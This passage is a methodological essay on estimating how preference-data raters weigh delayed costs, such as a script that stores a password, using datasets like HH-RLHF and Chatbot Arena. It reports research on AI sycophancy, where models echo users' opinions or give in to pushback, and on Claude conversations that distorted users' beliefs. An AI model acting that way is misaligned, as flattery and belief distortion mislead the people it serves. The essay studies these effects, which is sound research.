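Even a clear pattern in the votes may have little to do with how the finished assistant behaves. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train on preference pairs. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests at each stage. One measures whether the model gives in when challenged on a correct answer, another measures whether it echoes the user's opinions, and the third is the ELEPHANT benchmark.

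After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. During that stage, Tülu 3's rate of echoing opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, while its rate of giving in to pushback fell from 50.9% to 45.1%.

The preference pairs leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and used it to score the training data. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones for all three models. But for two of them, the fine-tuning data scored about as high on average, and all three were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs.

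Sharma and colleagues had already seen signs of this in Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Some forms of sycophancy grew while it trained against a reward model, but they were already present when that training began. The evidence from the three open models is also limited. The models are small, and larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of their fine-tuning examples, so raters' votes may have shaped those examples indirectly.

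In the import script example, an assistant might store passwords in its code because the example scripts it imitated did so, even if no rater ever gave too little weight to a later cost. A discount estimated from votes would describe the raters and what their votes reward. Finding out whether it also explains the assistant's habits would require comparing the model before and after preference training.

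### From agreement to future costs

Much of the method can be used for delayed costs. The coder can compare both answers without seeing the vote, people can check a sample of the labels, and a second and third coder can show how much the result depends on the first. The split by validity also applies. If a rater needs the import script once, on a private machine, and deletes it the same evening, the quick version may be the better choice. A coder who labels every stored password as a delayed cost would count that choice as shortsighted, much as the early coding counted agreement with a correct user as sycophancy.

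The +1, 0 and −1 labels are not enough to estimate discounting, because they record which answer has more of something but not how much more. Suppose that in the invented dataset every immediate cost has a severity of 1 and every cost after 30 days has a severity of 2. With the coefficients used earlier, an immediate cost lowers an answer's score by 0.80 and a delayed one lowers it by 0.48 × 2 = 0.96. A regression on these labels would return 0.80 and 0.96, a ratio of 1.20. The raters would seem to care more about delayed costs than immediate ones, although their true D is 0.60.

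Sharma and colleagues' regression also shrinks every coefficient towards zero, which helps it predict new votes but can distort the ratio between two coefficients. If it reduced the invented coefficients from 0.80 and 0.48 to 0.70 and 0.38, their ratio, D, would fall from 0.60 to 0.54.

The greatest difficulty in coding future costs, compared with agreement, is that they aren't in the text. A coder can label agreement from the user's claim and the reply alone. To label the cost of the stored password, the coder has to guess whether anyone will share the file, when, and what a stranger would do with the password. The graders often disagreed about agreement even with all the evidence available, and coders will probably disagree more about forecasts. Expert consensus is also less useful for settling disagreements about forecasts. If five experts agree that a reply flatters the user, that is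 good evidence that it does, but if they agree that the password will leak within a year, they may all be wrong, and the dataset contains no outcome to check them against.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to coding future costs with a label they call stakes. It rates the harm that would follow if the user is wrong and the assistant agrees anyway, and a second label rates the harm of wrongly pushing back. A high rating means that significant harm, such as a major financial loss, is reasonably likely. The rating combines severity and likelihood but leaves out delay, so a loss tomorrow and a loss in three years can get the same label. The preference for agreement also didn't change consistently with stakes. From low to high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and hardly changed in Community Alignment. If raters took more care when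 more was at risk, we would expect the fall in HH-RLHF but not the rise in Chatbot Arena.

Raters can also see agreement more easily than a future cost, because someone who has just typed an opinion knows at once whether the answer shares it. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers without internet access two answers to each, one that corrected the misconception and one that argued for it persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They presumably cared about the truth just as much in those cases but were worse at finding it. They also had an answer in front of them that explained the mistake, whereas the rater who compared the two import scripts may have had no more warning than a few extra set-up steps in the careful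 one.

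## Choosing the dataset and checking which pairs it contains

A dataset is only useful for estimating a discount if enough of its pairs differ in delayed costs, since pairs with the same delayed costs add nothing to the estimate. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the votes. A researcher should check the measurable preferences first. When very few pairs differ in delayed cost, the coefficient on that cost is too imprecise to tell from zero, and the researcher could easily conclude wrongly that the raters ignored the future.

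Delayed costs can become underrepresented or overrepresented in a dataset when people write the prompts, when models generate the answers, when raters vote, and when the publisher releases only some of the votes.

### Which prompts people wrote

Many prompts, such as a request for a limerick, are unlikely to produce a pair in which either response has a delayed cost. For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues asked workers to bring any task that could be done entirely in text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. Decisions often have delayed costs, but the mix of topics depended on very few people. When Bai and colleagues assessed their most prolific workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. If none of those 20 needed software, pairs like the two import scripts will be scarce.

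The harmlessness comparisons include many delayed costs, such as the serious harm that could follow from help with a bank robbery, but they are poorly suited to estimating time discounting. The workers presumably weren't planning a robbery, and they were following instructions when they picked the more harmful answer. A discount fitted to their choices would mostly reflect those instructions. Without these comparisons, about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons remain, by Bai and colleagues' count.

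Chatbot Arena users bring their own problems, and LMArena reports a substantial rise in coding prompts by mid-2025, so its 140,000-vote release is the most promising place to look for import scripts. The French government runs a similar site for mostly French-speaking users, which had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Those votes are open to researchers, who could use them to check whether a discount estimated from Arena also holds there.

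Researchers' own filtering can remove the relevant prompts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as coding and mathematics. That makes sense in a study of subjective preferences, but it excludes the import script example, so their results cannot show how raters judge code that causes trouble later.

### How the answers came about

The same prompt can produce a useful or a useless pair, depending on where the answers come from. Movva and colleagues show this by comparing Community Alignment with PRISM, an earlier dataset in which about 1,400 people talked to language models (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*). Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. In PRISM, the first answers in a conversation came from a pool of 21 models. In Community Alignment, a single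 model wrote all four answers. For the opening turn, Zhang and colleagues had it write three answers meant to differ in their values and one ordinary answer.

To find out how the answers in each pair differed, Movva and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the answers differed, for example "uses emojis". A second model labelled 300 other pairs using only the description, and the researchers kept the feature only if those labels matched its values better than chance. They used the raters' votes only after these steps,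 to test which features predicted the raters' choices when the difference in length was held constant.

In PRISM, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. On abortion, for example, one answer might give information while another declined to. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly consistent and the content varied, such as between luxury and budget recommendations. Asking a model for answers with diverse values did produce them, so asking for one quick script and one careful one would probably work too, but only when collecting new data.

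Movva and colleagues list 160 features with reliable descriptions across seven datasets, and none describes a delayed cost. This is only weak evidence that such costs are absent. Stored passwords, expiring trial keys and bad pension advice have little wording in common, so they are unlikely to share one of 32 features. The coding prompts had also already been removed.

The feature closest to a delayed cost is an emphasis on sustainability in Community Alignment, which lowers an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability lost because it had nothing to do with the requests. For example, one user asked how a beginner could build a website, and the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of being online. A coder who counted environmental damage as a delayed cost might mistake this for steep discounting. In the same dataset, gradual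 preparation before acting raises the win rate by 13 points, but this doesn't prove patience, because going step by step may simply be better advice for a beginner.

In HH-RLHF, the two answers could come from one model or from two. For about 54,000 comparisons, Bai and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which the model drafted several answers, usually 16, and a reward model trained on earlier votes selected the highest-scoring one. If the earlier raters disliked extra set-up steps, this filter would tend to discard a careful script that included them, leaving later raters with two quick answers to compare.

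Chatbot Arena normally pairs answers from different models, which makes it more likely that only one of the two scripts stores the password. But the site does not show all models equally often. Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs of models with similar performance, because those take the most votes to rank. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models appeared in early 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique led by the AI company Cohere, which has its own models on the site. At the peak, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

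LMArena disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* but confirmed that it shows the best models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that open models account for 38.6% of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. The site is now called Arena. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have an equal chance of being shown, with extra exposure for new and leading ones. The policy requires only 20% of comparisons to be between two public models, so the rest can include an unreleased model under a code name.

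Singh and colleagues worry that uneven sampling of models distorts the leaderboard. It also matters for estimating a discount, because a habit with delayed costs, such as storing passwords, may belong to only a few models. If those models rarely appear, there will be few useful pairs, and if they appear constantly, most of the delayed costs in the data will come with their tone and formatting. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM picked up the styles of particular models and favoured some of them. A researcher could similarly mistake raters' liking for a model's style for indifference to its delayed costs. Taking both answers from one model reduces this problem but makes them more likely to have the same flaw.

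### How earlier votes shape later pairs

A rater's early choice can remove the trade-off from later comparisons in the same conversation. HH-RLHF continues each conversation from the chosen answer. If a rater picks the quick script, which stores the password, and then asks for an error log, both new answers will probably build on that script and store the password too. Only the first comparison is then a trade-off pair, and a typical conversation has about four comparisons. Patient raters who picked the careful script also see different later pairs from impatient raters, so those pairs depend on the trait the researcher wants to measure.

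| Dataset | First answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Two, from one or two models | Two more, following the chosen answer |
| Chatbot Arena since May 2025 | Two, from two models | Two from newly drawn models, following the winning answer |
| PRISM | Four in most cases, from a pool of 21 models | Two, from one model |
| Community Alignment | Four, from one model | Four, from one model |

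Ties complicate the Arena data further because, after a tie or a vote that both answers are bad, each new model starts from the previous answer on its own side. One may start from a script with a stored password and the other from a script without one, so the coder has to work out which costs the new answers added. The simplest safeguard is to keep only the first vote in each session. First votes make up about 70% of the release, and LMArena used only first votes when it counted topics and languages in data from the new interface. In HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard about three-quarters of the comparisons.

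HH-RLHF has no ties because Bai and colleagues dropped them, along with the weakest preferences. Many of the dropped votes may have come from raters torn between a script that works now and a safer one. Dropping these votes makes the remaining preferences look stronger. If it enlarges b₀ and b₃₀ by the same factor, D stays the same, but the researcher has fewer trade-off pairs. The Arena release keeps ties, so a researcher can use it to check how much dropping them changes the results.

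Filters can also remove relevant conversations. To keep the models anonymous, Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that named a model or a company such as OpenAI. Someone asking for a script that uses OpenAI's service will probably name the company, so this filter would remove the request. Such requests are relevant because the script needs a secret key, which a poor answer might store in the code. For the first public release, LMSYS (2023) tried to remove every conversation with personal data, which may have removed requests containing real customer records. It flagged unsafe conversations but did not remove all of them.

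The 140,000-vote release contains less than 0.2% of the site's more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). In its policy, the site promises to share portions of the data but gives no rule for selecting them, so trade-off pairs may be more or less common in the release than on the site.

### Counting the trade-off pairs

Suppose the two answers differ in delayed cost in 2,000 (4%) of the invented dataset's 50,000 comparisons. In 1,500 of these, the answer with the smaller delayed cost is also at least as good today. The remaining 500, or 1% of the dataset, are trade-off pairs.

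The other 1,500 pairs are useful, but they cannot show the weight of a delayed cost on their own. Suppose one answer is better today by 0.80 in log-odds, and a delayed cost subtracts 0.48, as before. When the better answer also avoids the delayed cost, its lead is 1.28 and it wins 78% of the votes. A researcher who saw only pairs like this could explain the 78% equally well with a larger lead in quality and no weight on the delayed cost. In a trade-off pair, the better answer has the delayed cost, so its lead shrinks to 0.32 and it wins 58%. Half the difference between 1.28 and 0.32 is 0.48, the weight of the delayed cost, provided that the lead in quality is the same in both groups.

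The general condition, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call latent positivity in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, is that every combination of the features that matter to raters must have some chance of appearing. Researchers can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together, however much data they have, and they need much more data if the features usually occur together.

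Five hundred pairs are few for estimating a discount curve. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Splitting the pairs into five equal delay groups to trace the curve would leave 100 in each and raise the standard error to 5 points. In the example above, the answer that is better today wins 50% of the votes if raters do not discount, 58% if D is 0.60, and 69% if they ignore the delayed cost. Even if the researcher knew everything else exactly, a win rate of 58% in a group of 100 would give a 95% interval for D from 0.08 to above 1. Using all 500 pairs at a single delay would narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.82. Reducing the standard error of b₃₀ to the 0.05 assumed earlier would take about 1,600 such pairs at 30 days alone.

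These figures assume that every vote is independent, so they are too optimistic when several pairs come from the same conversation or the same choice. The researcher usually cannot collect repeated votes on one pair. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, prompts in the Arena release almost never recur across pairs of models, so the win rate has to pool hundreds of different requests.

Refusals could inflate the count of trade-off pairs. They fit the definition because they are worse today for the person who asked but avoid any later harm from complying. Movva and colleagues' refusal feature is active in 16% of Arena pairs, compared with the 1% in the invented dataset, and refusing lowers an answer's win rate in Arena by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, raters favoured answers that deflected unethical requests, and engaging with violent or illegal ones lowered the win rate by 14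 points.

Refusals need a separate analysis, and the researcher should not count them towards the 500. A researcher who coded them all as trade-off pairs might conclude, without good evidence, that Arena users are impatient and HH-RLHF workers patient. Many of the refused Arena prompts asked for sexual or otherwise toxic text, and the users may have seen no later cost in getting it. The HH-RLHF result partly reflects the instructions for the harmlessness task.

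### Pilot counts, stratified samples and reweighting

Before paying coders to label 50,000 comparisons, a researcher can run a pilot count on a random sample. The count can follow the layout in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which reports, for 2,500 training pairs, how often a feature such as jargon appears in both answers, in neither, only in the chosen one or only in the rejected one. When just one answer was structured, for example, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For delayed costs, the researcher would count the pairs in which only one answer has the cost or one has more of it.

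A pilot of 2,500 comparisons from the invented dataset would turn up about 25 trade-off pairs, which would imply between 320 and 740 in the whole dataset, at 95% confidence. If the pilot found only two or three, the researcher could stop and look for other data. The researcher should also use the pilot to count pairs that differ in immediate costs, which are needed to estimate b₀, and to check that the delays vary.

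Stratified sampling finds more trade-off pairs for the same money. The researcher first runs a cheap screen over the whole dataset, using, for instance, the code marker in the Arena release or a language model. Suppose the screen flags 5,000 of the 50,000 comparisons, and these contain 400 of the 500 trade-off pairs. If the coders can label 6,000 comparisons, they label all the flagged ones and a random 1,000 of the other 45,000. They would find about 402 trade-off pairs on average, compared with about 60 in a simple random sample of 6,000. The screen should use only the prompt and the answers. If it also used the vote, it might pick up more pairs in which the quick answer won, which would make the raters look less patient than they are.

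Each unflagged comparison in the sample represents 45 in the dataset, so it gets a weight of 45. This makes the sample representative again but greatly reduces precision. The two unflagged trade-off pairs count as much as 90 flagged ones, so an unusual vote on either could change the result. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this sample that is 490²/4,450, so the 402 pairs are about as informative as 54 equally weighted ones. It may be better to estimate D for the flagged requests alone and state that the estimate applies only to them.

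Weights can also correct for how often a site shows each pair of models. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. If a pair should make up 10% of comparisons but makes up only 2%, each of its votes counts five times. LMArena's list of key fields for the 2025 release does not include these probabilities, so a researcher would have to estimate them from how often each pair occurs. Chiang and colleagues chose weights that count every pair of models equally. To estimate a discount that describes ordinary use, a researcher should instead weight requests by how often people make them.

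If raters weigh costs the same way on every request, uneven sampling of prompts and models makes D less precise but doesn't bias it. Weighting matters when people discount differently for, say, software and medical advice, because an unweighted D then averages over whatever mix of requests the publisher released.

Reweighting cannot make up for pairs that were never sampled. Chiang and colleagues' method requires every pairing to have a sampling probability above zero, and Arena's claim that its scores stay unbiased under any sampling probabilities depends on the same condition. If a dataset never pairs a script that stores a password with one that does not, there are no votes to reweight, and the researcher has to find such pairs in another dataset or generate them and ask people to choose.

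## Writing the coding rules for cost, delay and visibility

Once the researcher has found enough trade-off pairs, coders turn the text of each answer into numbers for the discount equation. Coders who follow different rules can get different discounts from the same votes, so the researcher should settle the rules before coding begins.

The closest existing scheme comes from *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a system that judges whether a request is safe for an AI model to answer. Language models list everyone a helpful answer could affect and what could happen to them. They then label each effect for likelihood, severity and whether it is immediate or "downstream". A formula adds up the effects, and one of its weights is a discount on downstream ones. But Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 requests labelled harmful or benign, so the discount reflects how requests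 were labelled for safety rather than how raters choose between answers. Shuffling the immediacy labels at random also barely changed how well the system classified requests.

The scheme needs several changes before it can be used to estimate D(t). It has only two delays, which is too few to trace a curve. Its lowest likelihood band covers everything under 30%, so a 1% risk and a 29% risk get the same label. Its highest severity level describes harm as "imminently threatening", so coders may score a harm lower just because it is further off. It also gives coders too many effects to label, about 90 for a single answer, because each request has more than ten affected parties, with at least three actions for each party and at least three effects per action.

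### The coding sheet

In the sheet below, coders list at most five costs per answer. Each cost gets one row, except that a cost that continues over time gets one row per delay category.

| Field | Entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cost | Time, money, health, emotional, social, privacy, or public and environmental | Choose the main type |
| Severity | A number, where 1 is half an hour of lost work or 50 dollars | Score the cost as if it had arrived today |
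| Probability | 0–100% | The chance that the cost arrives if the user follows the answer |
| Delay | At once, 1–7 days, 8–60 days, 2–6 months, 6–12 months, or over a year | The most likely time of arrival, counted from the vote |
| Visibility | 0–100% | The share of test readers who notice the cost |
| Who bears it | The user, an organisation, other people, or society and the environment | Use separate rows if several parties pay |
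| Confidence | 1 (a guess) to 3 (well supported) | How sure the coder is of severity, probability and delay |

Costs in time and money are easy to convert into units of severity. For other costs, the coder estimates how many hours of lost work would be equally bad. This is reasonable for a week of worry but hardly for a serious injury, so the main estimate should use costs in time and money.

Severity and probability need separate fields because a mild, certain cost and a severe, unlikely one could otherwise get the same score. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) asks judges separately how intense a harm would be if it occurred and how plausible it was by 2029. To keep delay out of the severity score, one coder can describe the cost and its timing, and a second can score its severity from a description without dates.

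The two fields then combine into the cost terms of the discount equation:

Cₜ(A) = sum of (severity × probability) over all costs of answer A at delay t

This formula treats a 10% chance of losing five hours like the certain loss of half an hour, but raters may not. If they ignore small risks altogether, they will look impatient, because delayed costs tend to be less certain than immediate ones. In Li and colleagues' fitted formula, low-likelihood effects had almost no weight. A researcher can check for this bias by estimating D again from the likely costs alone.

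Coders will be least confident about distant costs. Dropping every row with a confidence of 1 would therefore remove much of the evidence about long delays, so it is better to keep those rows and use the confidence scores when correcting for coder error.

### Coding the two import scripts

The table shows the sheet for the import script, with invented entries throughout.

| Answer and cost | Type | Severity | Probability | Delay | Visibility | Who bears it | Confidence |
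|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: clean-up after the password leaks | Money | 20 | 3.5% | 6–12 months | 20% | Organisation | 2 |
| Quick: customers deal with stolen records | Time | 40 | 1% | 6–12 months | 10% | Other people | 1 |
| Careful: first set-up | Time | 0.5 | 100% | At once | 90% | User | 3 |
| Careful: set-up again on a new computer | Time | 0.5 | 40% | 6–12 months | 30% | User | 2 |

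The clean-up would cost 1,000 dollars, or 20 units. The coder estimates a 7% chance that somebody shares the file outside the firm and a 50% chance that a stranger then misuses the password, which gives a 3.5% chance of both. The expected cost is therefore 0.7 units, 1.4 times the 0.5 units for the fifteen-minute set-up. For the stolen records, the coder assumes that 200 customers would each lose six minutes, or 20 hours in total.

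At 6–12 months, the quick script has an expected cost of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units and the careful one 0.2, a difference of 0.9. With b₀ at 0.80, the set-up adds 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the log-odds of choosing the quick script, and the delayed costs subtract 0.80 × D × 0.9. These effects cancel when D is about 0.56. If the scripts were otherwise equally good, a rater who knew about all these costs and had a D above that value would be more likely to choose the careful one.

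### Baseline, use and third parties

Coders should measure the costs of both answers against the rater's position just before reading them, because any shared baseline cancels when the model subtracts one answer's costs from the other's. If a coder instead compared the answers with each other, scoring the careful script as 0.5 units worse and the quick one as 0.5 units better, the subtraction would count the set-up cost twice.

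Coders also have to decide whether to assume that the user acts on the answer, and the evidence on how often people do is mixed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and discussing it with ChatGPT or another person did not change what they gave. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees AI recommendations for their pension investments, and the typical person who changed their investments made about half of the recommended adjustment. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

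The simplest rule is to assume that the user follows the answer as written, for the purpose stated in the prompt. If users follow only half of all advice, every expected cost is half as large, and the ratio b₃₀/b₀ stays the same. The rule biases the estimate if people run code at once but carry out only half of any long-term plan. The coded delayed costs are then twice as large as they should be, which halves the estimated D. Code and long-term advice therefore need separate estimates as a check.

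Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Who's in Charge?* when they searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They mainly coded the potential for such harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending an AI-drafted message may never return to say so.

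The sheet should include costs to third parties, but the researcher should estimate D separately for costs that fall on the user. Suppose raters do not discount delayed costs but give half weight to costs that fall on others. If every immediate cost falls on the user and half of the delayed costs, weighted by severity, fall on others, delayed costs get an average weight of about 0.75. The raters would then appear to discount for delay, when they were only giving less weight to other people's costs. *AI Harmonics* (2025) lists individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment as possible victims of AI harm. The sheet uses a similar list but separates the user from everyone else.

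### Harms that build up over many answers

Denton and colleagues sort the long-term harms of AI into four areas. These areas are a good test of whether the sheet works for a single answer. The examples in the middle column are invented.

| Area of harm | Cost one answer could cause | Harm that needs repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | A full solution to a practice problem leaves a student unprepared for next week's test | Gradual loss of skill |
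| Social health | A user follows advice to cut off a friend after one quarrel | Less tolerance for friction with other people |
| Affective well-being | A user cancels a counselling appointment after false reassurance | Emotional dependence on the assistant |
| Identity and agency | A user resigns after the assistant confirms a false belief that colleagues are spying on them | Loss of trust in one's own judgement |

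Coders can fill in every field for the costs in the middle column, although the probabilities will be rough. They cannot do so for the harms in the last column. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, has a similar limit. It scores only what a judge can see in a single response, such as flattery or an offer to replace human company, and leaves out requirements about long-term interaction. A coder could likewise record that an answer encourages dependence, but would have no basis for saying how severe the resulting harm will be or when it will occur.

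Coders should mark harms that accumulate over many answers as "builds up" and leave the severity blank. Dividing the total harm equally among the answers can misstate the harm from each one. Suppose a programmer who relies on an assistant 200 times in a year later has to spend 40 hours relearning. An equal share is 12 minutes per answer, or 0.4 units, but the first 50 answers may do no damage and later ones may do much more than their share. In many pairs the harm would cancel anyway. For example, if an assistant wrote both import scripts, the programmer gets equally little practice from either.

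### Judging from the date of the vote

A coder in 2026 knows which advice from 2023 turned out badly, but the rater did not know this when voting. Coders should therefore enter only costs that a well-informed person could have foreseen on the date of the vote, and give each cost the probability that such a person would have assigned to it then. The stored password passes this test because programmers had known the risk for many years.

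Breaking this rule can bias the estimate even if the coder gets every outcome right. For example, ten similar answers from 2023 might each recommend a different free software package with a 10% chance of being abandoned within two years, which would cost the user ten units. A coder who follows the rule enters an expected cost of one unit for every answer. A coder who looks up what happened enters ten units for the one package that was abandoned and zero for the other nine. The raters could not have known which package would be abandoned, so the looked-up costs do not predict their votes. This shrinks the coefficient on delayed costs towards zero and makes the raters appear to care less about the future than they do.

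Telling coders to ignore what they know about later events is unlikely to be enough. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites many studies in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how likely it had looked beforehand. A comparison from Jhang's experiment on language models could also be used to check coders. One group would see only the answer and its date, while the other would also learn what happened later and be told to ignore it. The difference between the two groups' probability estimates would show how much hindsight bias remains despite the instruction.

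Language models have a similar problem because their training text includes accounts written after the event. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model that appears to be forecasting may be repeating an outcome from its training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect with models whose training data stopped in different years. Trades based on one model's reading of news headlines earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) when each year's headlines went to a version trained only up to the year before, and 33.0 when the newest version read them all. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier work that found such bias even with prompts designed to prevent it.

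A model trained only on text from before the vote would solve this problem, but its coding may be poor. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a series of such models, including one trained only on text up to 1999, and notes that the restriction limits their performance. They are about the size of open models with two or three billion parameters, which is small for judging how a password might leak. They would be more useful for checking a sample of a stronger model's probabilities.

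Coders who look things up need a fixed collection of documents from before the vote, because search engines' date filters are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a date-restricted search that returned a page dated January 2024 containing news of the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. For any probability above a few per cent, the coder should also note what evidence was available at the time.

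### Why coders must not see the vote

The researcher wants to know whether the coded costs explain the votes, so the votes must not influence the coding. Suppose the quick answer wins 58 of 100 similar, invented pairs. A coder who cannot see the votes gives the quick answer's delayed cost a severity of 2 in every pair. A coder who can see them may assume that the risk was small whenever the rater chose the quick answer, and so enter 1 in those 58 pairs and 3 in the other 42. The coded cost then predicts every vote, so the estimate of b₃₀ becomes enormous and the raters appear to care far more about next month than about today. A coder who thinks raters are shortsighted might adjust the scores the other way, which would make b₃₀ negative.

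An instruction to ignore the vote would probably not fix this. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that each text was a revision with a low earlier score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by as much as 0.7 points, even though the earlier scores were random. A warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. The average shift was close to zero for code reviews, so the import script might be safer than most requests. But in a separate test on company data with known correct labels, a note with a wrong label changed 10% of the judgements that had been correct.

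To hide the votes from coders, the researcher should shuffle the order of the two answers, remove the model names, and cut the conversation off after the pair, as well as deleting the vote column. Later turns can reveal which answer won, as they do in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the researcher must also remove the written reasons. A language model used as a coder may still have been trained on the public dataset, including the votes.

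Two published methods deliberately use the vote, for purposes that justify it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, wanted to stop a model from drifting towards a few popular features as it trained on its own answers. To find out which features people had preferred, they told GPT-4o which answer had won each of 10,000 comparisons and asked it why, with five options in each of five areas, such as tone and informativeness. This makes sense for summarising which features people seem to prefer. But if a researcher asked GPT-4o in the same way how much each rater cared about later costs, it would probably infer patience from a vote for the careful script. The regression would then find that patient raters choose careful scripts, but GPT-4o would have labelled them patient because of those choices.

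In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues use the vote to decide how much to trust it. A language model estimates the probability p that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. With their settings for the larger of two datasets, the vote then gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.40 − p)))

Scoring the chosen answer is essential to Horter and colleagues' method. On the smaller dataset, the trained model was right 54.6% of the time when the method scored the chosen answer. When the method judged only whether the situation invited bias, the model was right 9.4% of the time, no better than with no correction (9.9%). Horter and colleagues could measure this because their questions had known unbiased answers.

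No such answer exists for how much a rater should care about next month. Suppose the language model gives each vote for a quick answer a p of 0.6 and each vote for a careful one a p of 0.2. The weights are then 0.0025 and 0.9975. In the 100 pairs above, the 58 votes for the quick answer would have almost no influence, while the 42 votes for the careful answer would count almost fully. The weighting would make the raters seem patient even though most of the votes were for the quick answer.

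### Who should judge visibility

Experts should code severity, probability and delay, because these depend on how the world works. For example, when SafetyAnalyst was given a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under twelve months, it identified no physical harm to the babies, whereas a paediatrician would immediately think of infant botulism.

The same expertise makes a paediatrician a bad judge of what a typical rater would notice. A security engineer sees the stored password immediately and would probably put its visibility near 100%. Visibility scores should therefore come from people who resemble the original raters, such as crowdworkers for HH-RLHF or people who occasionally write scripts for Arena's coding prompts. These scorers should not see the experts' codes or the original vote.

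To measure visibility, the researcher can give each reader the prompt and both answers for two minutes, have them choose one, and then ask them to write down anything that might go wrong with either. The question has to be open-ended, because asking whether it is safe to store a password in a script would point out the problem. If 4 of 20 readers mention the password, the problem's visibility is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 42%. The datasets described earlier don't show how long raters spent on each choice, so the researcher should also try shorter and longer times. Testing all 500 invented trade-off pairs with 20 readers each would take about 330 hours of reading.

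Readers in 2026 may also notice more flaws in AI answers than raters did in 2023. The test would then overstate how visible the costs were to the original raters, and the researcher could conclude that those raters saw and discounted costs they had missed.

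## Measuring coder error and correcting for it

Even with good rules, coders will get some costs wrong. D is a ratio of two coefficients, so it would not change if these errors shrank every coefficient by the same proportion. But coders probably make more errors about costs months away than about immediate ones, and that difference alone can make patient raters look shortsighted.

### What agreement statistics measure

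Researchers usually check coding by having two coders label the same items and counting how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one label is very common. If only 1 answer in 20 has a delayed cost, two coders who always write "none" agree every time and find nothing. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates.

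Suppose two coders check 100 invented answers for a delayed cost. Both coders say "yes" to 10 answers, both say "no" to 80, and each alone says "yes" to another 5. They agree on 90% of the answers. Each says "yes" 15% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745, and κ is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

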